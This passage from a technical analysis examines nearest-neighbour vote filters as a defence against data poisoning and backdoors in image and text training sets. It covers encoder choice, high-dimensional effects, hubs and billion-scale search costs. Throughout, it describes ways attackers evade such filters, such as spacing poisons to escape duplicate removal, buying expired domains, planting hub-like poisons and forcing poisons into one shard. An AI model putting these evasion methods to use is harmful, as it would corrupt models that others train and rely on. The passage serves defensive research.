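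The explanation for the failure does apply to label votes. Both kinds of filter work best when errors are independent, which coordinated poisons are not. If five other poisons lie close to a poison, its distance to its fifth neighbour is small. If those five also share its label, they are enough to tie a vote with k = 10, and the filter keeps tied examples.

Koh and colleagues argued that researchers should test defences against attacks designed to beat them. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) did this for a filter that compares the neighbours of an image with the neighbours of its caption. The filter removed an average of 98.4% of poisons across 19 attack set-ups, along with 5.4% of the clean data, but it failed in some tests where the attacker knew how it worked. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that poisoned text survived 11 defences that act on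 the training data, four of them based on embeddings. None of these experiments tested a vote on class labels, so the case against the plain disagreement filter depends more on the filter's arithmetic than on recent experiments.

### Removing near-duplicates

An obvious defence against planted groups is to delete near-duplicates before the vote. If the attacker submitted 250 copies of one photograph, only one would remain, and with k = 10 all ten of its neighbours would vote against its label. This is a sensible first step because it stops the simplest attacks and removes little honest data.

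Koh and colleagues considered a defender who discards repeated points, and noted that small random differences between the poisons would get around this. Poisons can win the nearest-neighbour vote without being nearly identical, as long as they are closer to one another than to the honest examples.

Many poisons could sit close together without any two counting as duplicates. Suppose the defender treats two examples as duplicates if their embeddings are less than a distance t apart. In D dimensions, a ball of radius 2t can hold at least 2<sup>D</sup> points that are all at least t apart. With ten dimensions that is 1,024 points, so 250 poisons could fit inside without a single duplicate pair. The attacker still has to find real photographs or texts with those embeddings, which may be difficult. Increasing t leaves less room for poisons, but it also deletes more unpoisoned photographs of similar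 things, and the 250 malamutes would be among the first deleted because they form a tight group.

### Limiting the votes from each source

Another fix is to limit how many votes can come from each website or account. The filter could go through an example's neighbours in order of distance, taking at most three from each website, until it had k voters. If 250 poisons came from five websites, they would then have at most 15 votes in any neighbourhood. Setting k to 31 would leave at least 16 clean neighbours, which would outvote the poisons if they shared a label. Without the cap, k would have to be at least 499.

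If each source is capped, the attacker needs many sources as well as many poisons, but that may not be expensive. Han and colleagues cite work by Carlini and colleagues on LAION-400M, a dataset that stores 400 million image-caption pairs as links. Someone could have gained control of 0.01% of it, or about 40,000 examples, by buying expired web domains that it still linked to. A purchased domain also looks like an established source, so a rule that trusts only older websites might not exclude it.

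A cap can also remove honest data. If all 250 malamutes came from one breed club's website, each would get at most three votes from the others. With k = 10, they would lose seven to three and be removed, whereas an uncapped vote would keep them. Specialised data often come from a single hospital, archive or club, so a cap would be risky for the small classes it is meant to protect.

### Attacks on neighbour classifiers

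An attacker has to control the vote at a wrongly labelled poison's position to keep it in the data. Research on k-NN classifiers addresses nearly the same problem, except that the attacker wants to control the vote on a test input. *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors* (Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld, 2023) points out that an attacker never needs to add more than k/2 examples, rounded up, to change one prediction.

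Changing as many predictions as possible with a fixed number of additions is harder. With k = 1, a new example changes a prediction if it lies closer to the test input than the current nearest neighbour. These positions form a ball around each test input, and the attacker wants a position inside as many balls as possible. Vartanian and colleagues proved that finding the best position is NP-hard even for a single added example, so no known efficient method always finds it.

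This hardness gives defenders little protection, because an attacker does not need the best position, and an approximate search was effective in their experiments on real data. For attackers who flip labels, Ihara Centurion, Chubarian and colleagues gave an algorithm in *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* that gets provably close to the best possible attack. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of examples, but doubly exponentially with the number of dimensions. It would be far too slow for an embedding with several hundred dimensions, though an attacker could again accept a weaker attack.

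### Keeping the encoder secret

Vartanian and colleagues assume that the attacker knows all the training data, the value of k and how the classifier measures distance. If a defender keeps the encoder secret, the attacker can't check which neighbours a poison will have. This should help against poisons that depend on precise positions in one embedding.

Keeping the filter's encoder secret is less useful against a group of photographs that really are alike, because any good encoder will place them close together. In a related test, Jagielski and colleagues used one network's embeddings to choose groups of CIFAR-10 images and then attacked a different network. The attack was weaker than when they used the victim's own embeddings, but accuracy on the ten worst-affected groups still fell by about 16 percentage points. The victim model was undefended, so this is only indirect evidence about evading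 a filter.

Vartanian and colleagues instead reduced the number of dimensions in the embedding. On images of handwritten digits, this made their attack up to 26% less effective and raised the classifier's error by less than 1%.

### What a certificate guarantees

There is also a proof in the defender's favour. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, calculated how many poisons a neighbour vote can withstand, wherever the attacker puts them. Let s<sub>a</sub> be the number of votes for the winning label and s<sub>b</sub> the number for the runner-up. One poison can at most take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If ties count as losses, the result cannot change as long as

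$$\text{number of poisons}\ \le\ \left\lceil\frac{s_a-s_b}{2}\right\rceil-1.$$

Jia and colleagues used k = 5,000 by default. If a test image gets 3,000 votes for "frog" and 1,000 for "ship", its prediction is safe against 999 poisons. A better encoder widens these gaps in votes. With 500 poisons in CIFAR-10, CLIP embeddings raised the share of test images with a guaranteed correct prediction by 43%. The guarantee assumes that nobody has poisoned the encoder.

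The certificate covers a k-NN classifier's prediction for a test input, not the removal of training examples, but the same counting applies to a disagreement filter. If an example's correct label leads the vote among its neighbours by 2,000, an attacker with 999 poisons cannot make the filter remove the example. If a poison's 500 honest neighbours all have a different label, 249 other poisons cannot prevent its removal. That gives the limit of 250 in the table above.

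The guarantee is much weaker for small classes. An example from a class of 250 can lead by at most 249 votes, so the formula covers no more than 124 poisons. In the experiments by Jia and colleagues, a larger k made the guarantees weaken less as the number of poisons grew, but lowered accuracy when there was no attack.

The certificate also does not extend to a neural network trained on the filtered data. Even if the k-NN vote is guaranteed to classify a particular airplane image correctly, a network trained on the same examples could classify it as a frog. A defender who wants the guarantee has to use the k-NN vote itself as the classifier.

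### Poisons with correct labels

Changing k or capping votes does not help when a poison's label is correct and the poison stays within its own class. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the "cat" labels unchanged. After training, adding a hat to a photograph of something else made the model more likely to classify it as a cat. If an encoder places an altered training image among other cats, the image's neighbours all agree with its label, so a disagreement filter does not remove it.

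The vote removes poisons like this only as often as it removes ordinary examples. At that rate, the filter would have found about two of the 500 gradient-matching poisons in the retest of Deep k-NN. It found at least 19, so some of them were distinguishable from ordinary examples.

Gradient matching can work without moving poisons out of their class because an example's effect on training depends on its gradient, which involves every layer of the network, and not just on its embedding. A small change to the pixels can therefore shift the gradient in a direction useful to the attacker while the example keeps nearly the same neighbours.

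Backdoors with flipped labels are an intermediate case, because whether the filter catches them depends on the encoder. Suppose an attacker adds a small trigger to photographs of dogs and labels them "cat". If the encoder ignores the trigger, the photographs stay among correctly labelled dogs, and the filter flags them. If it responds strongly to the trigger, they may cluster together, so that their neighbours are also labelled "cat" and the filter misses them. As with accidental labelling errors, an encoder trained on other data is safer than one trained on the suspect labels.

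How well a neighbour vote works depends on whether an example's label matches those of its neighbours, regardless of who chose that label. Such a vote worked well against the label flips that Paudice and colleagues tested, so Han and colleagues oversimplify when they describe Deep k-NN as suited to clean-label attacks and as offering no advantage when an attacker manipulates labels.

Other kinds of filter also struggle with correctly labelled poisons. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, no method can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature. For example, a tennis ball already works as a trigger for a model trained on unaltered ImageNet, because adding one to another photograph can make the model classify it as "tennis ball". Removing the training images responsible would delete legitimate data.

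They assume instead that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data set. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's output changes when one more training example contains it. This measure is closer to what makes an attack work than a count of neighbouring labels is, and their method detected a variety of standard backdoors. But they note that a rare dog breed is also a strong feature, because the model's accuracy on that breed improves quickly with each extra photograph. The 250 malamutes could therefore look suspicious by this measure too.

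## What do high-dimensional embeddings do to the vote?

The pet photographs in the first section had one coordinate each, so most of them had close neighbours. In an embedding with 768 or 4,096 numbers, an example's nearest neighbours may be almost as far away as everything else, and a few examples may vote far more often than the rest. How much this matters depends less on the length of the embedding than on how the encoder arranges the data within it.

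### Nearest neighbours can be far away

Wilson's theorem assumes that an example's neighbours are close enough to have the same class probabilities. To see how close they are, suppose n examples are spread evenly through a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A smaller cube with sides of length s has volume s<sup>d</sup>, so it holds about n × s<sup>d</sup> examples. Setting this equal to k gives

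$$s=\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/d}.$$

With a billion examples, a cube that holds ten of them (k = 10) is 2.5% as wide as the whole data set in 5 dimensions, 40% as wide in 20 and 83% as wide in 100.

Adding data hardly helps in high dimensions, because halving s takes 2<sup>d</sup> times as many examples. That is 32 times as many in 5 dimensions and about a million times as many in 20. Kuncheva and Galar cite an analysis by Fukunaga and Hummels, which similarly found that more examples reduce the bias of the 1-NN error efficiently in few dimensions but not in many.

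Distant neighbours harm the vote only if their true class differs from that of the example being checked. If an encoder places all huskies in one broad region, a husky's ten nearest neighbours can be far apart and still all be huskies. The risk is greater for small classes and for examples near a border between classes, because a wide neighbourhood there includes examples from other classes.

### Distances become similar

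Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved a condition under which the nearest example is almost as far away as the farthest. Let δ be the distance between a query q and a randomly chosen example x. The condition is that the relative variance of this distance tends to zero as the number of dimensions grows:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}[\delta(q,x)]}{\mathbb{E}[\delta(q,x)]^2}\to 0.$$

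For a fixed number of examples, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest then tends to 1. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025), which applies the theorem to modern vector search, calls such a search problem unstable. Beyer and colleagues showed that the effect can appear in as few as 10 to 15 dimensions.

Suppose every coordinate is an independent draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In 768 dimensions, the distance between two examples then averages 39.2, with a standard deviation of only about 1. A tiny change to an embedding can then reorder its neighbours, so the vote is not much better than a vote among randomly chosen examples.

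*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports the same loss of contrast in standardised Gaussian, uniform, heavy-tailed and sparse data, and concludes that high dimension itself makes retrieval less reliable. But the result is different for data with classes, which these synthetic data lack.

Suppose two classes have centres that differ by 1 in every coordinate. In 768 dimensions, examples are about 39.2 apart within a class and about 48.0 apart between classes. Both distances vary by only about 1, so nearly all of an example's neighbours belong to its own class. In 10 dimensions the distances are about 4.5 and 5.5 and still vary by about 1, so the classes overlap heavily. The extra dimensions make the vote more accurate here because the gap between the classes grows as fast as the distances do, which keeps the relative variance above zero.

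The result depends on how many coordinates distinguish the classes. If the centres differ in only 10 of the 768 coordinates, the average distance between classes is 39.3 instead of 39.2, a difference too small to distinguish from random variation.

Distances within each class concentrate even when the classes are well separated. This is harmless if every member of the class has the same true label, because it doesn't matter which huskies vote on a husky, but it causes errors if the encoder separates dogs from other animals and not one breed from another. If 10,000 huskies and 250 malamutes share a cluster, ten neighbours chosen almost at random would include 0.24 malamutes on average, so the filter would remove nearly every correctly labelled malamute.

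### Hubs

Each example has a list of k nearest neighbours, so the average example appears on k lists. In high-dimensional data, a few examples, called hubs, can appear on far more than k lists, while many others appear on none.

Hubs tend to lie near the centre of the data or of a cluster. In the 768-dimensional normal data, the average squared distance from an example x to the others is ‖x‖² + 768. A typical example has ‖x‖² = 768, and one with ‖x‖² = 690 is about 2.6% closer to the others on average. Because most distances differ by only a few per cent, that difference is enough to put the example on a great many neighbour lists. It would hardly matter in two dimensions, where an example's list contains only nearby examples.

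A mislabelled hub therefore casts many wrong votes. With k = 10, a hub that appears on 1,000 neighbour lists casts as many votes as 100 ordinary examples. It still has only one vote in each neighbourhood, so it changes the result only where the vote is already close.

If labelling errors are random, hubs do not change the filter's expected recall. Each neighbour list contains k different examples, each with the same chance of a wrong label, so the binomial formula for honest errors still applies. But hubs make the filter's mistakes less evenly spread. If several hubs in one region have the same wrong label, the filter can fail throughout that region.

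An attacker could deliberately place six poisons with the same label so that they all appear on the same 1,000 nearest-neighbour lists. When k = 10, they would win all 1,000 votes. The filter might remove the poisons themselves, since their own neighbours could outvote them. But Deep k-NN looks for neighbours in the original data set, so the poisons' votes would still count and the filter would also delete the correctly labelled examples they outvoted.

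One remedy is to count a neighbour's vote only if the two examples are on each other's lists. With k = 10, a hub on 1,000 lists could then vote at most ten times, because its own list has only ten neighbours. But some examples would have few voters or none.

Another remedy, local scaling, adjusts each distance for how crowded the surroundings are:

$$\delta'(x,y)=\frac{\delta(x,y)}{\sqrt{r_k(x)\,r_k(y)}},$$

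where r<sub>k</sub> is the distance from an example to its k-th nearest neighbour. Suppose r<sub>k</sub> is 10 for the example under test. A hub at distance 9 with r<sub>k</sub> = 4 has a scaled distance of 1.42, and an ordinary example at distance 10 with r<sub>k</sub> = 10 has a scaled distance of 1. The ordinary example is now the closer of the two.

Neither remedy breaks up a tight group of poisoned examples, because they appear in one another's neighbour lists and the scaled distances between them stay small. There is also little direct evidence that correcting for hubs improves a disagreement filter. Peri and colleagues used plain Euclidean distance, so they did not test this.

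The closest evidence comes from Dang and colleagues, who found that cosine similarity outperformed the dot product at detecting wrong labels in text at every noise level they tested. The dot product gives higher scores to longer embeddings, which can turn them into hubs, while cosine similarity ignores length. This could explain the difference, but they did not measure hubs.

### Intrinsic dimension

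The usual reply to these problems is that the number of coordinates in an embedding overstates its dimension. A point on a helix has three coordinates in space, but a single number, the distance along the curve, is enough to locate it, so the helix has an intrinsic dimension of 1. Similarly, an embedding's 768 coordinates may vary together in only a few directions, and the d in the radius formula should be the number of those directions.

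Local intrinsic dimension measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from one point. If F(r) is the share of the data within distance r of that point, Huang and colleagues define it as

$$\text{LID}=\lim_{r\to 0}\frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}.$$

If F(r) is proportional to r<sup>d</sup>, this equals d. Doubling the radius then includes four times as many examples when d is 2 and about a thousand times as many when d is 10. Huang and colleagues also use the estimate to adjust an outlier score.

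Real data sets are finite, so the limit has to be estimated. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, use a standard maximum-likelihood formula:

$$\hat m_K=\left[\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{T_K}{T_j}\right]^{-1},$$

where T<sub>j</sub> is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour. If an example's five nearest neighbours are at distances 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, the estimate is 3.3. If they are at 0.90, 0.93, 0.95, 0.98 and 1, it is 16. Neighbours at nearly equal distances therefore indicate a high dimension.

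A simpler method, TwoNN, estimates intrinsic dimension from only the ratio of each point's second-nearest-neighbour distance to its nearest-neighbour distance. If density is locally constant, the median of this ratio is 2<sup>1/d</sup>, where d is the intrinsic dimension. That is 1.41 in 2 dimensions and 1.05 in 15. *Twins* (2026) uses TwoNN to estimate the intrinsic dimension of image features from SigLIP, a model trained on image-text pairs, at about 15. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, applied it to embeddings of 10,000 Wikipedia texts. Their encoders take a prompt that describes the task, and the estimate varied with the prompt.

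| Embedding | Length | Estimated intrinsic dimension | Width s for k = 10 and a billion examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, images | 768 | 15 | 0.29 |
| gte-Qwen2, text, clustering prompt | 3,584 | 11 | 0.18 |
| gte-Qwen2, text, classification prompt | 3,584 | 22 | 0.43 |
| SFR-2, text, classification prompt | 4,096 | 37 | 0.61 |
| SFR-2, text, search-query prompt | 4,096 | 81 | 0.80 |

The last column applies the radius formula to these estimates. At d = 768, s would be 0.98, so the reply is correct that using the embedding length greatly overstates the problem. But a neighbourhood 29% or 43% as wide as the data set is still not local. The vote works in such an embedding because examples of the same class occupy the same region, even if they are not especially close to one another.

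Some estimates are even lower. *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables* (2025) reports an intrinsic dimension of about 8 for image embeddings from a small network trained like CLIP. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) used language models to write variations of a single medical text, then counted the linear directions needed to explain most of the variance among their embeddings. For variations generated by Llama-3.2-1B, the count ranged from 4 to 32 out of 768, depending on the randomness of the sampling.

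The range matters for an attacker who paraphrases one text many times and wants to avoid duplicate removal. By the packing argument in the previous section, a ball with a radius of twice the duplicate distance is guaranteed to have room for only 16 distinct poisons in 4 dimensions, but for over four billion in 32.

### Can the estimates be trusted?

In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) argue that these estimators do not measure the true intrinsic dimension. They prove that a step that stretches distances by at most some fixed factor cannot increase the intrinsic dimension, and nearly all neural networks are built from such steps. Yet the estimates typically rise through a network's early layers. They also show that the estimators underestimate the true value by more as that value grows.

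Schulte and Rügamer checked what else might cause the rise. The estimates followed how evenly the variance was spread over different directions. The length of the representation could not explain the rise in the language models they tested, because every layer's representation had 4,096 numbers.

Their objection is less serious for a neighbour vote than for a theory of neural networks. The vote depends on the distances between examples, and the estimators measure those distances whether or not the result is a true dimension. Extrapolating to a billion examples is less safe. Yu and colleagues found that the estimate rises as the neighbourhood shrinks. Ten neighbours out of a billion examples span a much smaller neighbourhood than ten out of 10,000, so the widths in the table are probably too small.

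### Choosing an encoder

A low intrinsic dimension helps only if the remaining directions separate the classes. An encoder that gave every photograph the same embedding would have an intrinsic dimension of zero but could not separate any classes. Using the network trained on CIFAR-10 labels lowered SimiFeat's score on CIFAR-100, which is a milder case of the same problem.

Among encoders that people use, though, lower estimates of intrinsic dimension tend to go with better performance. In *IdEst*, Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) compared 33 pretrained image encoders. They estimated intrinsic dimension from the total length of the shortest network of lines joining all the examples, because TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood formula both failed on points evenly spaced along a helix. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between this estimate and the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on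 the embeddings was −0.74. The pattern also held for classification by k-NN vote, which is close to what a disagreement filter does.

A defender could use this to shortlist encoders without any trusted labels. For the largest DINOv2 encoder in the comparison, the estimate took 13 minutes, while training and testing the classifier took 323 minutes. But models trained on images and text together, such as CLIP, deviated most from the pattern, and CLIP worked well for SimiFeat. A small test on correctly labelled examples would therefore be a better basis for the final choice.

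*Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) compared encoders for correcting wrong labels, a task closely related to deleting mislabelled examples. CLIP did best on RESISC45, a set of aerial photographs, with an error rate of 21.23%. On news articles, RoBERTa did better than the older XLNet, but the differences were smaller. The test covered labelling errors, so it does not show which encoder is best against an attacker.

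For text, the prompt can matter as much as the encoder. In the table above, the same model has an intrinsic dimension of 11 with a clustering prompt and 22 with a classification prompt. A defender checking reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" would want neighbours that express the same opinion, and a prompt about sentiment is more likely to produce them than one about topic. The best k also depends on the data. Dang and colleagues found that accuracy on a collection of short web texts began to decline once k exceeded 20.

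### Poisons and the encoder

An encoder that works well for accidental label errors can fail against an attack, because the vote can use only the differences that the encoder represents. The defender must often choose between the features of the model under attack and those of a separate encoder that does not respond to the attacker's changes.

| Poison | In the attacked model's features | In a separate encoder that ignores the change |
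|---|---|---|
| Dog labelled "cat", no trigger | may move to the cats after long training, so kept | stays with the dogs, so removed |
| Dog with a trigger, labelled "cat" | may join other triggered images or the cats, so kept | stays with the dogs, so removed |
| Frog altered to resemble an airplane, labelled "frog" | lies among the airplanes, so removed | stays with the frogs, so kept |
| Cat with a trigger, labelled "cat" | lies among cats or other triggered images, so kept | stays with the cats, so kept |

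A separate encoder is better against flipped labels but can be worse against clean-label poisons that work by moving within the attacked model's feature space. Running the filter once with each encoder and removing every example that either vote rejects would cover the first three rows, but it would still miss the triggered cats. If each run removed 0.6% of the clean data, as Deep k-NN did in its original collision test, the two together would remove at most 1.2%.

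Poisoned data can contaminate an encoder even when it is trained without class labels. Huang and colleagues trained CLIP models on poisoned image-caption pairs, and the triggered images formed a tight group far from the clean ones. If those images had class labels, each image's ten neighbours from the same group would all vote to keep it.

An encoder's design also affects how strongly it responds to a trigger. A backdoor that left the captions unchanged worked 95% of the time on a model with a ResNet-50 image encoder but only 19% with a vision transformer. The distance to the k-th neighbour ranked a poison above a clean example 97% of the time with the ResNet and 69% with the transformer. The transformer had barely learned the trigger, which made the attack weaker and its poisons harder to detect by distance.

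A downloaded encoder may already be poisoned. Huang and colleagues found 798 nearly identical pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, in a public collection of image-caption pairs. They then searched for a matching trigger in a public OpenCLIP model trained on a larger collection of the same kind. When they added the pattern they recovered to ImageNet test images, the model made the associated prediction 98.9% of the time.

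That backdoor was probably an accident, but an attacker could exploit one like it. If a pattern moves any photograph into the encoder's "cat" region, the attacker could add it to photographs of dogs and label them "cat". Their neighbours would then be real cats, whose labels agree. A second encoder trained on different data might not respond to the pattern, which is another reason to use two encoders.

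### Reducing the number of dimensions

If high dimension helps attackers, a defender could reduce it before looking for neighbours. The usual method is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Vartanian and colleagues used this defence successfully for k-NN classifiers, as mentioned in the previous section.

The synthetic tests suggest why the attack works. With normally distributed data, an attacker who added one example could change an average of 27% of ten target predictions in 2 dimensions, 53% in 8 and 100% in 32. The added example acts as an artificial hub because, in high-dimensional space, a single point can be closer to every target than the target's own nearest neighbours are.

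On real data, both the benefit and the loss of accuracy varied. The 26% drop in the attack's effectiveness on handwritten digits came from cutting 784 dimensions to 32, against an attacker who could add one example. Against an attacker who could add 20, the same cut reduced the attack's effectiveness by 12%. Reducing to 8 dimensions doubled the classifier's error, from 10% to 20%. On recordings from motion sensors, cutting 561 dimensions to 32 weakened the attack by only 8% to 11% and raised the error from 8.7% to 11.1%.

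Text embeddings can lose many more dimensions. Tsukagoshi and Sasano kept only the first 8 of gte-Qwen2's 3,584 dimensions, and its classification scores hardly fell. Keeping randomly chosen dimensions gave similar results. But the classification tasks had two to five classes each, such as positive and negative reviews, and eight dimensions are unlikely to be enough for a thousand classes. Clustering needed about 128 dimensions, and search got steadily worse as they removed more.

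Reducing the number of dimensions moderately may make little difference to a disagreement filter. If the data vary in only 15 directions, a careful reduction from 768 dimensions to 128 leaves most neighbours unchanged, including those within any group of poisons. Reducing below 15 gives a smaller s in the radius formula, but only because the new distances ignore real differences between examples.

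PCA is also most likely to discard the differences that matter to small classes. If a share p of the data differs from the rest by Δ in some direction, that difference adds p(1 − p)Δ² to the variance. For two breeds of equal size, this is 0.25Δ². For 250 malamutes among 10,000 huskies, it is only 0.024Δ², so PCA is much more likely to drop the direction that separates them. The same is true of a trigger that appears in few images. Dropping the trigger's direction could put mislabelled dogs back among the other dogs, where the vote would catch them. But PCA could also drop the direction that separates malamutes from huskies, and the filter could then delete the malamutes.

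## What changes when the corpus holds billions of examples?

Most of the experiments described so far used between a few hundred and a million examples. With a billion, finding neighbours takes a lot of computation. Poisoned examples can also be so rare that nearly everything the filter removes is clean, even if the filter is as accurate as before.

### The cost of exact search

A billion embeddings of 768 numbers, at two bytes per number, take up about 1.5 terabytes. Comparing two of them takes 768 multiplications and about as many additions, so comparing every example with every other takes

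$$10^9\times10^9\times768\times2\approx1.5\times10^{21}\ \text{operations}.$$

Comparing every pair of examples would take about 60 days on a GPU that performs 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. A corpus with ten times as many examples would require a hundred times as many comparisons.

| Examples | Storage | Exact comparison on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.5 GB | 5 seconds |
| 1 billion | 1.5 TB | 60 days |
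| 10 billion | 15 TB | 16 years |
| 100 billion | 150 TB | 1,600 years |

These times count every pair twice, once from each side, so comparing each pair only once could halve them. They also leave out picking the nearest neighbours from each list of distances, which can take a substantial share of the total time. Even so, a thousand GPUs could compare a billion examples in about an hour and a half, which is affordable for a company that trains large models. A hundred billion examples would take the same GPUs more than a year and a half.

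Computing the embeddings can take as much compute as comparing them. A text encoder with 7 billion parameters uses roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so embedding a billion documents of 500 tokens takes about 270 GPU-days. The compute for embedding grows only in proportion to the number of documents, so in a large enough corpus the comparisons take more.

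The number of neighbours also affects storage. Storing ten neighbours for each of a billion examples takes about 40 gigabytes, and storing 5,000 takes 20 terabytes. The recommended k for Deep k-NN is at least the size of a class, which would be a million if a billion examples were divided equally among 1,000 classes.

### Approximate search

Exact search compares each query with the whole corpus. Approximate search compares it with a small part, chosen so that it probably contains the nearest neighbours. There are two main ways to choose that part.

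A cell-based index, often called IVF, clusters the embeddings into cells. It compares each query with the cell centres, and then only with the examples in the few closest cells. If a billion examples are divided into 30,000 cells and the search opens 30 of them, it checks about a million examples, or 0.1% of the corpus. It misses any neighbour in an unopened cell, even one just across the border.

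A graph index links each example to similar ones. *PiPNN* (2026) describes the usual way to search it, called beam search. The search starts at some example and keeps a short list, the beam, of the examples closest to the query found so far. It repeatedly takes the closest one whose links it has not yet followed, adds the examples they lead to, and drops the farthest ones to keep the list short. It stops when it has followed the links of every example on the list. A longer list finds more of the true neighbours but takes more time.

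Graph indexes need fast access to both the embeddings and the links, and *I/O Optimizations for Graph-Based Disk-Resident Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026) notes that this runs into memory limits at around a billion examples. One remedy is to compress the embeddings. For example, a program can split each embedding's 768 numbers into 96 groups of eight and replace each group with a one-byte code for the most similar of 256 standard patterns. A billion embeddings then take 96 gigabytes instead of 1.5 terabytes. *LAANN* (2026) describes a system that searches with compressed embeddings and keeps most of the graph on disk. Disk reads then become the bottleneck, and searches in a billion examples follow longer paths and need more reads than searches in 100 million.

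Researchers measure these methods by search recall, the average share of an example's true ten nearest neighbours that the search finds. This differs from the filter's own recall. *NeuRoute* (2026) reports these speeds for collections of 100 million embeddings. The last column shows how long a billion queries would take at each speed.

| Index | Collection | Search recall | Queries per second | Time for a billion queries |
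|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVF-Flat (cells) | BigANN | 99.1% | 309 | 37 days |
| DiskANN (graph on disk) | BigANN | 98.2% | 4,996 | 2.3 days |
| HNSW (graph in memory) | BigANN | 99.8% | 28,084 | 10 hours |
| DiskANN | Deep1B | 98.1% | 3,617 | 3.2 days |
| HNSW | Deep1B | 99.0% | 31,361 | 9 hours |

Cell-based indexes are very fast when they search only a few cells, but they slow down sharply when high search recall is required. Graph indexes do much better in that case.

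High search recall is also possible with a billion examples. *ANNLib* (2026) reports a best recall of 98.8% on a billion-example collection, compared with 97.6% for an earlier library. *Scalable Disk-Based Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search with Page-Aligned Graph* (2025) reports a disk-based index that answered 2.2 to 7.5 times as many queries per second as its competitors at 95% recall.

These figures are probably optimistic for a disagreement filter. According to *Sparse Neighborhood Graph-Based Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Revisited* (2025), the embeddings in three standard billion-example benchmarks have only 96 to 128 numbers. Computing a distance between 768-number embeddings takes six to eight times as much work. The benchmarks also retrieve only ten neighbours. A filter needs a k of at least 499 to outvote 250 poisons in one tight group, and a search for that many neighbours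 must examine far more examples than a search for ten.

Exact search is more competitive with approximate search here than in a search engine, because the filter has all its queries in advance and can process them in large batches. By the same arithmetic, comparing a billion queries with 100 million embeddings of 128 numbers would take one GPU about a day, which is faster than three of the five entries in the table. But the advantage of approximate search grows with the corpus.

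### What missed neighbours do to the vote

At 95% recall, every two searches for ten neighbours miss one true neighbour on average, and the next-nearest example takes its place. By the radius formula from the previous section, in data with 15 intrinsic dimensions the eleventh neighbour is only about 0.6% farther away than the tenth. The replacement is almost as likely as the missed neighbour to belong to the right class, so an occasional miss rarely changes the result.

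An average of 95% could also mean that nine searches in ten are perfect and the tenth misses half the neighbours. Bad searches do little harm if they are spread evenly over the corpus, but a small group far from the main mass of data may have few links leading into it, so searches there may fail more often. With exact search, the filter keeps a malamute whose ten nearest neighbours are all malamutes. If an approximate search misses six of them and returns huskies instead, the filter removes a correct label.

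Defenders can measure search recall separately for rare classes by running an exact search on a sample. For 10,000 sampled examples in a corpus of a billion, this takes one GPU less than a minute. They can also run the whole filter with approximate search, then repeat the vote with exact search for the examples it flags. The second step takes about 8.5 GPU-hours for six million flagged examples. It restores clean examples that were flagged because of missed neighbours, but it does not find poisons that the first vote wrongly kept.

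### Splitting the corpus into shards

A corpus of this size is normally stored in many pieces, called shards. Searching every shard for each example's neighbours and merging the results finds the true neighbours but saves no comparisons. It is faster to filter each shard as if it were the whole corpus. With 1,000 shards of a million examples each, exact comparison then takes one GPU about 85 minutes in total, instead of 60 days.

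Filtering random shards separately has much the same effect as using a larger k. An example's ten nearest neighbours within its shard are roughly a random ten of its 10,000 nearest neighbours in the whole corpus. A planted group of 250 poisons is scattered, with an average of one in every four shards, so clean neighbours outvote nearly all of them. The filter also deletes nearly all of the 250 malamutes surrounded by huskies, because they are scattered in the same way.

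A large enough attack still succeeds against a sharded corpus. If 0.01% of a billion examples are poisons and they form one tight group, each shard contains about 100 of them, and a poison's ten nearest neighbours are all other poisons. Without sharding, k would have to be about 200,000 for clean examples to outvote the poisons.

The attacker also must not be able to predict which shard a document will go to. If each shard holds the pages collected on one day, an attacker can get all the poisons into one shard by publishing them at once. A public formula that assigns each document by its content is no safer, because the attacker can make small edits until every poison falls in the same shard.

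### The argument from SETH

Until October 2026, the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) gave computer scientists a theoretical reason to believe that exact search in high dimensions could not be much faster than comparing all pairs. SETH is a conjecture about satisfiability problems, in which the task is to set n variables to true or false so that every clause in a list is true. Trying every setting takes about 2<sup>n</sup> steps. Under SETH, no algorithm is substantially faster once clauses may be long enough: for every ε > 0, there is a clause length for which no algorithm runs in time 2<sup>(1−ε)n</sup>.

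The link to neighbour search goes through a problem called orthogonal vectors. The variables are split into two halves, and every setting of each half gets a vector with one entry per clause. The entry is 0 if that setting alone makes the clause true, and 1 otherwise. In a small example from *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026), with its variables renamed, the first half is w and x, the second half is y and z, and the three clauses are "w or y", "not w or z" and "x or not y".

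Setting w to false and x to true gives the vector (1, 0, 0), since only the first clause is left unsatisfied. Setting y to true and z to false gives (0, 1, 1). The two vectors never have a 1 for the same clause, so their inner product is zero and the combined setting solves the puzzle. If y and z are both false, the second vector is (1, 1, 0). The inner product is now 1, because neither half satisfies the first clause.

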